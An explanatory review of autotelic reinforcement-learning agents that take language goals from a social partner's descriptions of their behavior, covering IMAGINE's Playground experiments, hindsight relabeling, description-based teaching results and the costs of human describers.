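# Social partners that describe an agent's behavior as a source of language goals for autotelic agents

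## Agents that set their own goals, and partners who describe what they do

An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end) is a learning program, or a robot running one, that sets its own goals and learns to reach them. Most learning agents get their goals from an engineer, who defines success in advance with a formula. An autotelic agent can instead get goals from what others say about its behavior. A social partner (a human, a script or a language model) watches the agent explore and describes what it did. The agent stores these descriptions and later tries to make them true. *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) presents IMAGINE, an example of this approach. A simulated hand moves among toy-like objects in a flat world, and a scripted partner comments with phrases such as "grasp red cat".

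### Reinforcement learning with one goal and with many

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the positions of its hand and nearby objects, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and a reward function returns a number, the reward. The agent chooses actions using a rule called the policy, which training adjusts to maximize the total reward over an episode, meaning one run from a starting state to a stop. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent maximizes r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The reward function defines what the agent is trained to achieve, so the same training procedure produces different behavior with a different reward function.

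A policy of this kind serves only one purpose. A goal-conditioned policy takes both the state and a goal as input, so the same network can act differently in the same situation. For example, the hand moves toward the cat when the goal is "grasp red cat" and toward the corner when the goal is "go bottom left". *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues, dates the idea of one agent with many goals to 1993. In 2015, Schaul and colleagues showed that a single neural network could learn about many goals together and generalize to new ones.

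An autotelic agent selects its own goals, whereas in the usual multi-goal setup the experimenter picks the goal for each episode and supplies the reward. In *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents*, Teodorescu and Yuan (2022) use the term only for goal-conditioned agents that choose what to pursue in an environment that gives no rewards. The survey by Colas and colleagues uses it more broadly, for any agent that selects its own goals, even from a list that an engineer wrote. A more complete autotelic agent would also learn how to represent goals, which goals are valid, which to try next, and how to tell when it has reached one. A partner's descriptions can help with all of these except, perhaps, which goal to try next.

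### A goal needs a test

The survey defines a goal as a compact representation paired with a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. For "grasp red cat", the representation could be the sentence turned into a vector of numbers, and the function could return 1 when the hand holds the red cat and 0 otherwise. The agent needs the function to score its behavior and learn from the result, and it needs the representation so that its policy can select actions for that particular goal.

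Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, similarly distinguish the form of a goal from its meaning. They argue that a reward of 7 gets its meaning only from the behavior it ranks above other behavior, and that two reward functions with different numbers can express the same preference. The form also limits what a goal can mean. They cite a 2021 theorem by Abel and others that in any finite environment, there is some way of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no reward function can express if it depends only on the most recent experience. Similarly, an agent whose goals are sentences cannot aim at something its vocabulary has no words for.

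### Where goals come from

In the simplest case, engineers define the goals. In the robot-arm experiments in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), a goal is a target position for a box, given as three coordinates, and the arm succeeds if the box lies within a small tolerance of that point. This test is exact and takes little computation, but the arm can pursue only goals that are positions on or above the table. Engineers can make the goal space much larger by letting goals combine conditions such as "near", "on" and "holding", but the agent is still limited to the conditions they chose.

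People's goals look quite different. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, put participants in a simulated child's bedroom full of toys and asked them to invent a game for one player. They collected 98 games and wrote each one as a small program that scores a record of play. People reused a few structures heavily but also added unusual ones. Five common structures, such as those for throwing a ball into a bin, made up 47.5% of all the pieces in these programs, yet half of the 126 distinct structures appeared only once. Such a program is convenient because it includes the test for whether the goal has been met. But the researchers translated every game from English into code by hand, and an autotelic agent would have to do that translation itself.

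A second approach lets the agent collect goals from its own experience. It records camera images and trains a generative model to produce new images that resemble them. It then draws an image from the model and tries to make the world match it, measuring success by the distance between its current view and the target. Nobody has to list the goals, but the model mostly produces more of what the agent has already seen. The survey by Colas and colleagues describes such goals as lying within the "convex hull" of earlier ones, roughly the range of possible blends of past examples, and argues that this drastically limits the discovery of new behavior.

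Images are also too specific as goals. *ACTRCE* (Chan, Wu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a car that should avoid collisions. A huge number of camera frames show a car that is not crashing, and no single frame states the goal well, but the phrase "avoid collisions" covers all of them.

Goals given in words can also be recombined in new ways. Someone who has never seen a green cat can still ask for one. But combining goals doesn't automatically produce the behavior needed to reach them. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that wants a big piece of cheese and, depending on the day, either a small blue piece or a small pink one on the way. If the rat wants all three and averages the two routes it knows, it might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small pieces. It has to combine the goals first and then work out a new route. Likewise, a new sentence can give a language agent a goal,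 but the agent still has to learn how to reach it.

An agent that uses sentences as goals needs a partner who already speaks the language. Random strings of words are mostly nonsense, and the agent can't tell from the spelling of "red cat" which states contain one. Coordinates are easier to use as goals, because a program can draw them at random and check them by measuring a distance.

### Instruction, proposal and description

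Suppose a two-year-old is sitting on a carpet near a parent, with a red toy cat and a plastic cup. The parent could give an instruction, such as "pick up the cat". An instruction comes before the act, and the parent decides both what the child should do and whether the child has done it. The parent could instead make a proposal, such as "maybe the cat would like a drink". A proposal also comes before the act, but it leaves the choice to the child, who may ignore it or take it up the next day. Or the parent could wait until the child has grabbed the cat and then give a description, such as "you picked up the red cat", which doesn't ask the child to do anything.

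Describing is easier than giving sensible instructions or proposals, because the parent only has to watch and doesn't need to know what the child can do or what the toys allow. In the IMAGINE paper, Colas and colleagues argue that people also find it easier to give machines feedback after the fact, especially when nobody knows beforehand what effects are possible. That seems plausible, but their partner was a script, so the experiments do not measure how much effort a person would save. Unlike an instruction or a proposal, a true description names something that has just happened, so the agent can be sure that it is possible, at least from where it started.

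The drawback is that a description names only what the agent has already done. A parent who proposes giving the cat a drink can point the child toward something new. An agent that gets its goals only from descriptions needs another way to find goals it hasn't already achieved, which is why recombining sentences matters so much in this approach. The IMAGINE paper leaves a partner who proposes goals to future work.

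It is less clear how closely all this resembles real parenting. Colas and colleagues justify their choice partly by saying that parents rarely teach infants language by giving a command and then a reward. Sigaud, Akakzia and colleagues (2021) review more of the developmental literature in *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*. They report that parents do narrate what a child is doing, but that in the tutoring research they cite, tutors put much of their effort into keeping the child on the tutor's goal and away from the child's own. Education researchers place guided play, in which an adult steps into the child's own discoveries, between direct instruction and free play. A partner who only describes is closer to free play.

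### Hindsight relabeling

Descriptions also have a technical use in helping agents learn from failure. Chan and colleagues trained agents in a three-dimensional world based on the video game Doom. Suppose an agent has the goal "go to the armor" but ends up at a blue torch. It gets no reward and learns almost nothing from the episode. Hindsight relabeling keeps the recording but changes its goal to "go to blue torch", so the episode becomes an example of success with a reward of 1.

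The swap is legitimate because the goal influenced which actions the agent chose but not how the world responded to them. It does require an "off-policy" learning algorithm, one that can learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. Andrychowicz and colleagues, who introduced the method as Hindsight Experience Replay, tested it on a deliberately simple puzzle. The agent faces a row of n bits, flips one at a time, and sees no sign of progress until the whole row matches a target. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle only up to 13 bits. With relabeling, the same algorithm handled 50 bits, which allow about a quadrillion possible rows, too many to find the right one by luck. *GCHR* (2025) builds on the technique and allows the substitute goal to be any state that the agent reached later in the episode.

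The one requirement for relabeling is a way to find a goal that a given state satisfies. In the notation of Andrychowicz and colleagues, each goal g has a yes-or-no test f_g, and the method needs a mapping m from states to goals such that state s always passes the test for goal m(s). If the goal is a position for a box on a table, m just reads off where the box is. There is no such formula for sentences. Getting from a screen full of pixels to "go to blue torch" takes someone who can see the torch and knows what it is called. That person's description of the final state, if accurate, can serve as m(s).

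Chan and colleagues automated this job with a "teacher" program that read the game's internal data. Since one state can satisfy several sentences (the blue torch may also be the largest blue object), they allowed for several teachers. They also found that the agent needed negative examples, in which a teacher names a goal that the agent did not reach. On simple tasks, agents learned just as quickly when each goal was an arbitrary code instead of language. On compound tasks, which required the agent to reach two things in one episode, agents with language goals did better than agents with arbitrary codes, which succeeded only 24% of the time.

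Their agent was still not autotelic, because the environment gave it an instruction at the start of every episode. It used the teacher's descriptions only to learn from episodes in which it failed. An autotelic version would add descriptions such as "go to blue torch" to a list and choose its own next goal from that list.

### Piaget, Vygotsky and developmental robotics

The idea of learning from a commenting partner comes from child psychology. Jean Piaget described children who set their own goals and shape their own learning by handling the physical world. Lev Vygotsky thought mental abilities begin as exchanges with other people, which the child gradually takes over in a process he called internalization. Piaget noticed that young children narrate their own activities aloud and called this egocentric speech. Vygotsky saw planning in it, and children did more of it when the task got harder.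 In his view, the parent's commentary becomes the child's own talk and finally silent inner speech. Vygotsky also used the term "zone of proximal development" for what a child can do with help but not yet alone.

Developmental robotics, which builds robots to model how children learn, took up the idea of the self-directed child. From the late 2000s its researchers built robots that explored by setting themselves goals, and some of these learned to walk or use tools. Around 2020 this work was merging with deep reinforcement learning, which could handle richer inputs. In *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) complain that AI researchers had lost sight of earlier calls to bring in Vygotsky's ideas. They set out a research program of "Vygotskian" agents that would eventually produce the partner's language themselves. Sigaud and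 colleagues add the practical concern that an agent that decided everything alone would be useless to people and perhaps dangerous. They hope that teaching can influence which goals an agent forms without taking the choice away from it. The psychology explains why these researchers tried the method, but none of this is evidence that it works in machines.

### The loop

IMAGINE combines these ideas in a loop. The agent first explores without meaningful goals. At the end of an episode, the partner describes what the agent has done, and the agent adds each new sentence to its known goals. In later episodes, it picks a stored sentence and pursues it, judging for itself whether it has succeeded. It also recombines the sentences it knows. For example, after hearing about grasping a red lion, growing a red lion and grasping a green tree, it can come up with "grow green tree". It then tries to do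 this, though nobody has described that outcome to it or told it whether trees can grow.

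## What the partner says, how often, and at what cost

One can treat IMAGINE's partner as a function D that takes the last state of an episode, s_T, and returns a set of sentences, D(s_T). If the hand is holding a red cat when the episode ends, the set includes "you grasp red cat". The sentences describe only the final state, so an agent that picks up the cat and drops it before the end hears nothing about grasping. The partner can still describe growth, because the state records how much each object has changed since the start. What the agent can learn depends on which sentences D can return, whether they are true, whether any are missing, and how often the partner is present.

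### Playground and its 256 goals

Colas and colleagues wrote their partner as a script for Playground, a world they built. It is a flat square in which the agent controls a hand. At each step the agent chooses three numbers, two to move the hand and one to open or close it. Each scene contains three objects, which can be of 32 types: ten animals, ten plants, ten pieces of furniture, and two supplies (food and water). Every object is some shade of red, blue or green. The hand can pick up any object and bring supplies to the others. Animals grow when given food or water, plants grow only when given water, and furniture never grows.

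The agent receives a list of numbers that gives each object's type, position, color and size, and whether the hand is holding it, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize these things from images. The list doesn't include categories such as "animal" and "furniture", so the agent can learn those only from how the partner uses the words.

Every sentence in the partner's language starts with "go", "grasp" or "grow". "Go" takes a place, as in "go bottom left". "Grasp" takes a color or the word "any", and then a type of object or a category, as in "grasp red cat" or "grasp any plant". "Grow" works the same way but makes sense only for living things. A few sentences mention only a color, such as "grasp any blue thing". Colas and colleagues count 256 goals that the agent can achieve, including nine about places, roughly 150 about grasping and roughly 95 about growing.

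The partner never utters 64 of these sentences, which the researchers hold back to test whether agents understand combinations they haven't heard. Most of them (48) are about growing plants or "living things" in general. The rest include every sentence about grasping a fly and every sentence with the word "flower", so the agents never hear that word.

When the hand is holding a red cat, seven sentences about grasping are true, and the partner says five of them: "grasp red cat", "grasp any cat", "grasp red living_thing", "grasp any living_thing" and "grasp any red thing", each with "you" in front. It withholds "grasp red animal" and "grasp any animal" because both are test sentences. The partner has no synonyms, so it always describes the same fact in the same words.

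### Accuracy, exhaustiveness and presence

The default partner is ideal, apart from the sentences it withholds. Its descriptions are always true (accuracy), it gives every description that applies (exhaustiveness), and it comments on every episode (presence).

Exhaustiveness matters because the agent also learns from what the partner leaves out. If the agent has heard "grasp green chair" before and the partner doesn't say it at the end of an episode, the agent records the sentence as false of the final state. This inference is safe when the partner gives all the true sentences, and it supplies many negative examples without further input from the partner. If the partner overlooked some, the agent would record true sentences as false.

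Human partners would make mistakes, mention only one or two of the things the agent did, and be available for only part of the day.

### Setting out the toys

Before the episode begins, the agent also tells the partner which goal it has chosen, and the partner arranges the scene to make that goal possible. The partner adds any object the goal names, plus a supply if the goal starts with "grow". Random objects fill the remaining places, so a scene contains one random object for a goal such as "grow red cat" and three for a goal such as "go top". Colas and colleagues present this as a simple model of Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. The goal is within reach, and the random objects leave the agent something else to discover.

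This helps the agent a lot. If the script instead drew the type and color of all three objects uniformly at random, only about 3% of scenes would contain a red cat, and about 0.4% would contain both a red cat and something to feed it. An agent that chose to grow a red cat before looking at the scene would be unable to do so nearly all the time. Colas and colleagues mention, as future work, letting the agent look at the scene first and choose a goal that suits it, which would require less of the partner.

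The way the partner arranges the room can also give away part of the answer. When the goal is to grow a plant, the partner makes sure the room has water, while food, which doesn't make plants grow, appears only by chance. The partner never says that plants can grow, and IMAGINE's agents still have to discover for themselves that they should carry the water to the plant.

A NeurIPS reviewer of Colas and colleagues' paper asked what happens to the scene when the agent imagines an impossible goal. The published rules suggest that for "grow red lamp", the partner would put out a red lamp and a supply, and the agent would try and fail.

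### A partner who is often away

Colas and colleagues tested the effect of a less attentive partner. They ran four versions, each with five random seeds, half as many as in their main experiments. All the agents could imagine goals. The researchers compared them with a baseline agent that had an exhaustive, full-time partner but could not imagine goals. The baseline reached about half of the withheld test goals.

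In two versions the partner was still exhaustive but described only about a tenth of the episodes. When it had a 10% chance of being present in each episode, the agents did about as well on the test goals as the baseline. When it instead described the first 10% of episodes and none after that, they did significantly better than the baseline. The total amount of description was the same, so the timing made the difference. A plausible reason is that an agent with an attentive partner early on soon has a working test for its goals and can use it for the rest of training. Colas and colleagues compare this to children, who need less attention as they grow up.

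In the other two versions, the partner no longer gave every true description. It gave one true sentence and one false one, labeled as such, either after every episode or after half of them. The explicit negative example mattered because the agent could no longer infer that a description was false from the partner leaving it out. Agents in both versions again roughly matched the baseline.

These results are encouraging but incomplete. With five runs, a failure to find a significant difference is weak evidence that two agents are equally good. The baseline agent also had much more feedback than the others, so the comparison doesn't show how much imagination helps when feedback is scarce. Testing that would require an agent without imagination but with the same part-time partner. Colas and colleagues also describe these versions only in terms of feedback, and don't say whether the partner kept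 arranging scenes in the episodes it didn't describe. If it did, even the agent whose partner "left" had scenes arranged for it until the end.

The IMAGINE experiments did not relax the assumption that the partner is accurate. The same NeurIPS reviewer asked why, and the published paper lists unreliable feedback as future work. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when the partner is sometimes wrong.

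### Is describing what parents do?

Colas and colleagues claim that parents rarely teach language by command and reward, citing a book on language acquisition by the psychologist Michael Tomasello and a 1992 study of how American, French and Japanese mothers respond to their infants.

This claim is narrower than "parents rarely give instructions", since a parent can give a child instructions all day without following each one with a reward. In the tutoring research that Sigaud and colleagues review, children assembling blocks had a short period of free play before the tutor began steering them toward a set goal and trying to keep them from giving up in frustration. A partner modeled on that tutor would describe the agent's behavior for a while and then start asking it to do things.

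IMAGINE's partner also describes things differently from a parent, who wouldn't recite five true sentences about the same cat. A NeurIPS reviewer doubted whether the psychology cited in the paper shows that language changes how children explore, since children mature in many other ways while they are learning to talk. The developmental evidence makes a describing partner reasonable to study, but it doesn't establish that children get their goals from a partner's descriptions.

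### When would anyone describe but not grade?

A different NeurIPS reviewer raised a more basic objection, asking Colas and colleagues for real cases in which a person is available to label what an agent has done but not to say whether it reached its goal. If the person can do both, it isn't obvious why the agent should rely on descriptions.

IMAGINE's setup makes the objection harder to answer. The agent announces its goal at the start so that the partner can arrange the scene. A partner who knows the goal and sees the result could just say whether the agent achieved it.

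The partner's descriptions already show whether the agent reached its goal. If the agent was trying to grasp a green chair and the partner's list doesn't include "grasp green chair", the agent failed. The list also shows which of the partner's other 191 sentences are true of the agent's behavior, while a yes-or-no grade covers only the one goal and is nearly always a no early in training. So the better argument for descriptions is that they carry more information than a grade, even when both are available.

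In some real cases, too, nobody can grade. Earlier robot training leaves many recordings, and a viewer may not know or care what the robot was trying to do but can still say what it did. Nair, Mitchell and colleagues (2021) had crowd workers describe such recordings in *Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation*.

### Descriptions against rewards and demonstrations

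*Interactive Learning from Activity Description* (Nguyen, Misra and colleagues, 2021) measured how useful descriptions are compared with other kinds of teaching. Its agent isn't autotelic, because every episode starts with a request, such as to enter a house, go down the hall and stop outside the bathroom. An untrained agent goes somewhere else. The teacher then describes the route it took, perhaps through the living room and toward the pool table. The agent stores the description with its actions and trains itself to produce those actions when given that description as a request. This resembles hindsight relabeling, but the agent has no reward function.

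The experiments used two tasks. In one, the agent navigates through photographs of real houses. In the other, it edits words in response to requests such as "replace all n with c" by writing a regular expression, a formula for finding and replacing text. Other agents learned the same tasks from demonstrations of the correct actions, from a yes-or-no reward at the end of each episode, or from a graded reward for how close they came. The table gives averages over five runs. The last two columns show how many teacher responses each agent needed to reach 30% success in navigation and 85% in word editing on separate validation examples.

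| What the teacher gives | Test success, navigation | Test success, word editing | Responses needed, navigation | Responses needed, word editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 32.0% | 93.0% | 45,000 | 118,000 |
| Descriptions | 31.9% | 89.0% | 406,000 | 573,000 |
| Yes-or-no reward | 20.5% | 0% | never reached | never reached |
| Graded reward | 11.3% | 0% | never reached | never reached |

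Agents that learn from descriptions end up performing nearly as well as those that learn from demonstrations and far better than those that learn from rewards, which supports the idea that a description gives the agent more information than a reward does. But they need five to nine times as many responses from the teacher as agents that learn from demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues caution that these counts don't measure effort, because a sentence may be easier or harder to give than a demonstration, depending on the teacher. In word editing, for example, a teacher has to know how to write regular expressions to give a demonstration, but only has to look at the words before and after the edit to describe it.

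Descriptions worked only because the agent had help exploring. Early in training, Nguyen and colleagues mixed the agent's behavior with sensible-looking behavior from another policy, such as routes through a house that don't hit walls or go in circles. Without this mixture, success stayed at 0% in navigation and 0.2% in word editing. The teacher can describe aimless behavior, but those descriptions don't teach the agent much about the requests it will get. IMAGINE's agents face a milder form of this problem because, in a small square with three objects, they soon do something worth describing.

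Nguyen and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the average mix of actions the agent has tried can be from the mix that the requests call for. The result covers only episodes with a single action and a teacher whose descriptions match the language of the requests perfectly. After t rounds of training, the difference is at most (1/σ)√(2 ln|A| / t), where |A| is the number of possible actions and σ measures how well the teacher's descriptions tell actions apart. A partner with a vague vocabulary therefore slows the agent down even if everything it says is true. If two actions always get the same description, σ is zero and the guarantee no longer holds. If every action gets its own words, the error shrinks steadily with training, and even a very large set of actions raises the limit only slightly because |A| enters through its logarithm.

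### A partner who proposes goals

A partner who only describes the agent's behavior can't point to something the agent has never done, but the partner in *Help Me Explore* (Akakzia, Serris and colleagues, 2022) can. The agent in that study is a simulated robot arm with five blocks. A goal is an arrangement of the blocks, written as 30 yes-or-no facts about which blocks are close together and which are on top of which. About 70,000 arrangements are physically possible.

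The agent usually picks its own goals from the arrangements it has already seen. Occasionally the partner proposes a familiar arrangement that is one move away from an unfamiliar one. If the agent builds the familiar one, the partner proposes the unfamiliar one next. For instance, the partner might ask for a stack of three blocks and then a stack of four. If the agent fails at the new arrangement, it remembers the pair and practices it later on its own.

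Agents learned all 11 kinds of arrangement in the test, including stacks of five, with the partner involved in only 0.2% of episodes. Agents that worked alone never discovered stacks of four or five. They found some other arrangements by accident, such as two separate stacks of two, but couldn't build them reliably until a partner guided them through an easier step. Practice also mattered, since agents with the same amount of help but no memory for failed proposals struggled. Each result comes from five seeds.

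This 0.2% isn't directly comparable with IMAGINE's 10%, because the tasks differ and the proposing partner needs far more knowledge. Akakzia and colleagues gave it a complete map of the possible arrangements, with links between those one move apart, and a running list of everything the agent had discovered. It passed the agent arrangements in a code rather than in sentences, and the agent understood this code from the start, so it never had to learn the partner's language. A partner that describes needs neither the map nor the list, but has to speak much more often. The two kinds of help would combine well, since descriptions could teach the agent the language that a partner later uses to make a few well-chosen proposals.

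### Human describers

All these partners were programs. Nguyen and colleagues say they simulated their teachers because human ones are expensive and hard to reproduce. They trained a model on requests that people had written for known routes, then used it to describe the agent's routes. To weed out bad descriptions, they added a filter that a human teacher would not have. A second model followed each description, and they kept the description only if that model did something similar to what the agent had done.

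In their word-editing task, even a careful teacher can also mislead the agent. Suppose the agent replaces every n with c, turning "embolden" into "emboldec". A teacher who sees only the two words could just as well say that the agent replaced the last letter. This description fits the result but not the rule the agent applied, so the agent would learn the wrong meaning. Nguyen and colleagues dealt with this by showing the teacher several words at once.

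Nair and colleagues had real people describe 3,000 short recordings of a robot arm at a desk, made while another program was still learning to control it. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, wrote two descriptions of each recording. They had to phrase these as commands, such as "open the left drawer", and mention only what the robot had achieved. If it tried to pick up a marker and narrowly failed, they were to write something like "reach to the marker". The researchers used these sentences and the first and last camera images of each recording to train a model to judge whether a command had been carried out. A planner then used the model to choose the robot's actions.

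Workers often wrote that the robot was doing nothing, or that they couldn't tell what it was doing. The researchers discarded those recordings, which left 1,600 of the original 3,000. The robot succeeded in 66% of trials across five tasks with the cleaned data, compared with 26% with the raw data. These figures are rough because there were only ten trials per task, but the difference is large. Nair and colleagues explain that "do nothing" labels swamped the others and that workers also used them when they were unsure. An autotelic agent would have the same problem, since early in training it mostly does nothing that a person would recognize.

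The workers' wording varied as well. The 6,000 descriptions contained 1,699 different sentences. In the cleaned data, "open the left drawer" appears 140 times, "open left drawer" 101 times and the less specific "open the drawer" 55 times. Nair and colleagues used recordings with a different sentence as examples of failure, so a recording labeled "open left drawer" could wrongly count as a failure to "open the left drawer". They accepted some of these errors and relied on a language model, already trained on ordinary text, to give similar sentences similar representations. In a separate simulation, where volunteers creatively reworded the commands, the robot succeeded 46% of the time with the language model and 21% without it. IMAGINE's agents start with no knowledge of language, so they would store "open the left drawer" and "open left drawer" as two goals and would have to learn from experience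 that the two mean the same thing.

Nair and colleagues don't report what the descriptions cost or how often two workers agreed about the same recording. If each description took roughly ten seconds, their 6,000 would take about 17 hours, and the 406,000 in Nguyen and colleagues' navigation task would take more than 1,100. A full run of IMAGINE lasts about 96,000 episodes, so at the same rate a person who made one comment after each episode would need about 270 hours, and one who described only the first tenth would need about 27. Colas and colleagues suggest that results like these could make human partners practical, and 27 hours is feasible. But their part-time partner gave every true sentence in its repertoire and never made a mistake, while a tired person with ten seconds per episode would leave out true sentences and make errors.

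The workers in this study also never interacted with the robot. They described old recordings, and their descriptions did not affect what the robot did next. The same was true of an earlier project by Lynch and Sermanet (cited by Nair and colleagues), in which crowd workers labeled recordings of people operating a robot by remote control. Neither project shows how an agent that picks its own goals would develop if a person commented on its behavior as it acted, or how long that person would keep commenting.

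## How a description becomes a goal the agent can pursue

Suppose an episode ends with the agent's hand holding a red cat, and the partner says "you grasp red cat". IMAGINE drops the word "you" and keeps "grasp red cat" as a goal. No other translation is needed, because the partner's descriptions and the agent's goals use the same grammar. Learning to test whether the goal has been met takes much more work, because the agent has three words and a list of numbers about the scene, and it isn't told which numbers made the words true. It has to learn that by comparing many episodes.

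The agent gets its first descriptions by accident. While the agent knows no goals, it feeds its policy random numbers in place of a goal, and its hand moves aimlessly until it does something the partner can describe.

### Turning sentences into training examples

After each episode, the agent adds any new sentences to its known goals:

G_known ← G_known ∪ D(s_T)

As before, D(s_T) is the set of sentences the partner gives for the final state s_T, now without the "you". The agent then stores examples for training its goal-achievement reward function. The final state paired with "grasp red cat" is a positive example, with the label 1. Every known goal that the partner did not mention becomes a negative example, with the label 0:

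negatives = G_known \ D(s_T)

The backslash means "except those in". Once the agent knows all 192 of the partner's sentences, an episode in which five of them apply produces 187 negatives.

Lair, Colas and colleagues (2019) used the same rule in a forerunner of IMAGINE, described in *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning*. They explain that the partner only supplies sentences that match what happened, but a classifier also needs sentences that don't match. A classifier trained only on matches could get every training example right by always answering yes.

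### When the partner leaves something out

The rule counts any goal the partner doesn't mention as not achieved, so it depends on an exhaustive partner, one who mentions every goal the agent achieved. Suppose the agent knows three goals and ends an episode holding a red cat that hasn't grown. The table shows the labels the agent stores with an exhaustive partner and with one who says only "you grasp red cat".

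| Known goal | True of the final state? | Label, exhaustive partner | Label, terse partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| grasp red cat | yes | 1 | 1 |
| grasp any red thing | yes | 1 | 0 |
| grow red cat | no | 0 | 0 |

Everything the terse partner said was true, but the agent now has an example that wrongly labels a hand holding a red cat as not grasping any red thing.

The harm this does depends on how often the sentence is true. Suppose the hand ends up holding something red in 50 of 1,000 episodes, and the partner mentions it in 10 of them. The agent stores 10 positives and 990 negatives, 40 of them false. If it trained on these examples without rebalancing them, four out of five examples with a red thing in the hand would have the label 0, and the classifier would learn to output 0 for them. But IMAGINE fills its training batches so that 20% of the examples for each sentence are positive. The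 false negatives then make up only about 3%, so the classifier should still learn the right label. For a sentence that is true in half of all episodes, the same partner would produce false negatives that make up about 36% of the examples, and the classifier would learn the wrong label.

This is only a calculation. Colas and colleagues did not test the rule with a forgetful partner, because the partner in their less exhaustive versions supplied a negative example itself.

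Sentences the partner never says, such as the withheld "grasp red animal", do no harm because the agent doesn't know them as goals and so doesn't treat the partner's silence about them as a denial.

### Checking one object at a time

Before the agent can use a sentence, a sentence encoder, which is a network that reads the words in order, has to turn it into a vector of 100 numbers. The agent trains the encoder together with the reward function, so the vector comes to contain information that helps separate true sentences from false ones.

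The reward function then looks at the three objects in the scene separately. For each object i it takes a list, s_obj(i), of the object's features, the hand's position and grip, and how much all of these have changed since the start of the episode. It also converts the sentence vector into a list of weights between 0 and 1, written α^g, and multiplies the two lists entry by entry (⊙). This turns some features down and lets others through. A small network, f, converts the result into a score:

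r_i = f(s_obj(i) ⊙ α^g)

R(s, g) = 1 if r_1 > 0.5 or r_2 > 0.5 or r_3 > 0.5, and 0 otherwise

If the scene contains a lamp, a blue dog and a red cat in the agent's hand, their scores for "grasp red cat" might be 0.02, 0.05 and 0.97. An "or" combines these scores into a reward of 1. The partner never points at the cat and doesn't need to, because the "or" requires only one object with the right features. An exact "or" would block the error signal that trains the scoring network, so Colas and colleagues used a small neural network they had already trained to imitate one.

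The same network f scores all three objects, so what it learns about a cat in the first position on the list also applies to a cat in the third. A flat network, which takes the whole scene as one long list, has to learn this separately for each position.

One can interpret the weights after training. When a goal names a dog, the weights reduce the entry that marks an object as a dog and leave the entries for other types unchanged. The network then recognizes the dog by the missing signal, which works just as well as emphasizing that entry. For "go top", the weights emphasize the hand's vertical position, and for goals about growing, they emphasize the change in an object's size.

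This design assumes that a sentence is true whenever at least one object, considered alone, satisfies it. That holds for every "grasp" and "grow" sentence in Playground, and for "go" sentences because every object's list includes the hand's position. It would fail for "grasp the cat left of the table", because whether the cat is left of the table depends on the positions of both.

### How well the test works

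Colas and colleagues compared the two designs on 50,000 recorded episodes, separately from policy training. They trained each reward function on final states and tested it on states from any point in other episodes, which is how the agent uses it. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the function identifies most true cases and most of its positive outputs are correct. The percentage of correct outputs would be misleading because most sentences are false of any given state, so a function that always output "no" would score well.

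The object-by-object network scored 0.98 on sentences the partner uses and 0.64 on held-out ones. The flat network scored 0.60 and 0.22. Colas and colleagues judged these scores too low for training a policy, so they used the object-by-object network in all their other experiments.

A score of 0.64 is useful but far from reliable, and it varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.22). Part of the drop comes from the eight held-out sentences with the word "flower", which the agent never hears. But if every sentence counts equally, even a score of zero on all eight would explain only about a third of the drop. The agent therefore has a nearly perfect test for goals it has heard described, but a much rougher one for new combinations of words.

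### Training the policy on relabeled episodes

The agent stores each step of its movements in a second memory and trains its policy on them with hindsight relabeling. The partner's descriptions cover only the last state of each episode, so IMAGINE uses the learned reward function to find substitute goals for the other states.

For each stored step, the agent runs the reward function on 40 candidate goals. If the state satisfies any of them, the agent uses one of those as the substitute goal half the time, so that about half of the steps in each training batch carry a reward.

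Scanning matters because a goal picked at random would almost always be false. If five of 192 known sentences are true of a state, a single random pick has less than a 3% chance of being true, while a random set of 40 contains at least one true sentence about 69% of the time.

Relabeling also recovers achievements the partner misses, such as when the hand grasps a red cat but drops it before the episode ends. The reward function can still detect "grasp red cat" in the middle of the recording, and the policy can learn from that moment.

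The agent risks training on its own mistakes. If the reward function wrongly accepts a state as "grasp green chair", the policy learns to reach that state. An exhaustive partner corrects this indirectly. Each time an episode ends in that state, the partner doesn't mention a green chair, so the agent stores another negative example. The agent retrains the reward function on the collected examples every 1,200 episodes.

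The policy also processes objects one at a time, but it adds up the results instead of combining them with an "or", which lets it use information about several objects at once. To grow a plant, for instance, it needs the positions of both the plant and the water. After training, the agents achieved the goals the partner had described in 95% of attempts in new scenes. With a flat policy and the same kind of reward function, they achieved only 40%, so a good reward function isn't enough if the policy can't transfer what it learns from one object to another.

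### Two earlier systems

IMAGINE's relabeling builds on ACTRCE, the Doom-based system from the first section, which doesn't learn a reward function. ACTRCE's teacher supplies the negative examples directly, each time naming an object in the room that the agent did not reach. This avoids the problem with silence, but the teacher has to do more.

Chan and colleagues also tested whether a teacher should describe bad outcomes. In a grid world with colored goals and pools of lava, one teacher described only episodes in which the agent reached a goal, and another also gave descriptions such as "reach red lava". With six pools of lava, agents succeeded about 80% of the time with the second teacher and 63% with the first, though each figure comes from only two runs. Learning to reach lava evidently also teaches an agent something about navigating. ACTRCE could use these descriptions safely because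 the experimenters kept a separate list of goals for the agent to pursue. An agent that adopts every description as a goal has no such list, so it would sometimes try to reach the lava.

Agents also learned about as well when the teacher gave advice only during the first 1% of training, but the environment kept giving them goals and rewards after that. An IMAGINE agent whose partner left that early would have to rely on whatever reward function it had learned by then, so the 1% figure doesn't apply to IMAGINE.

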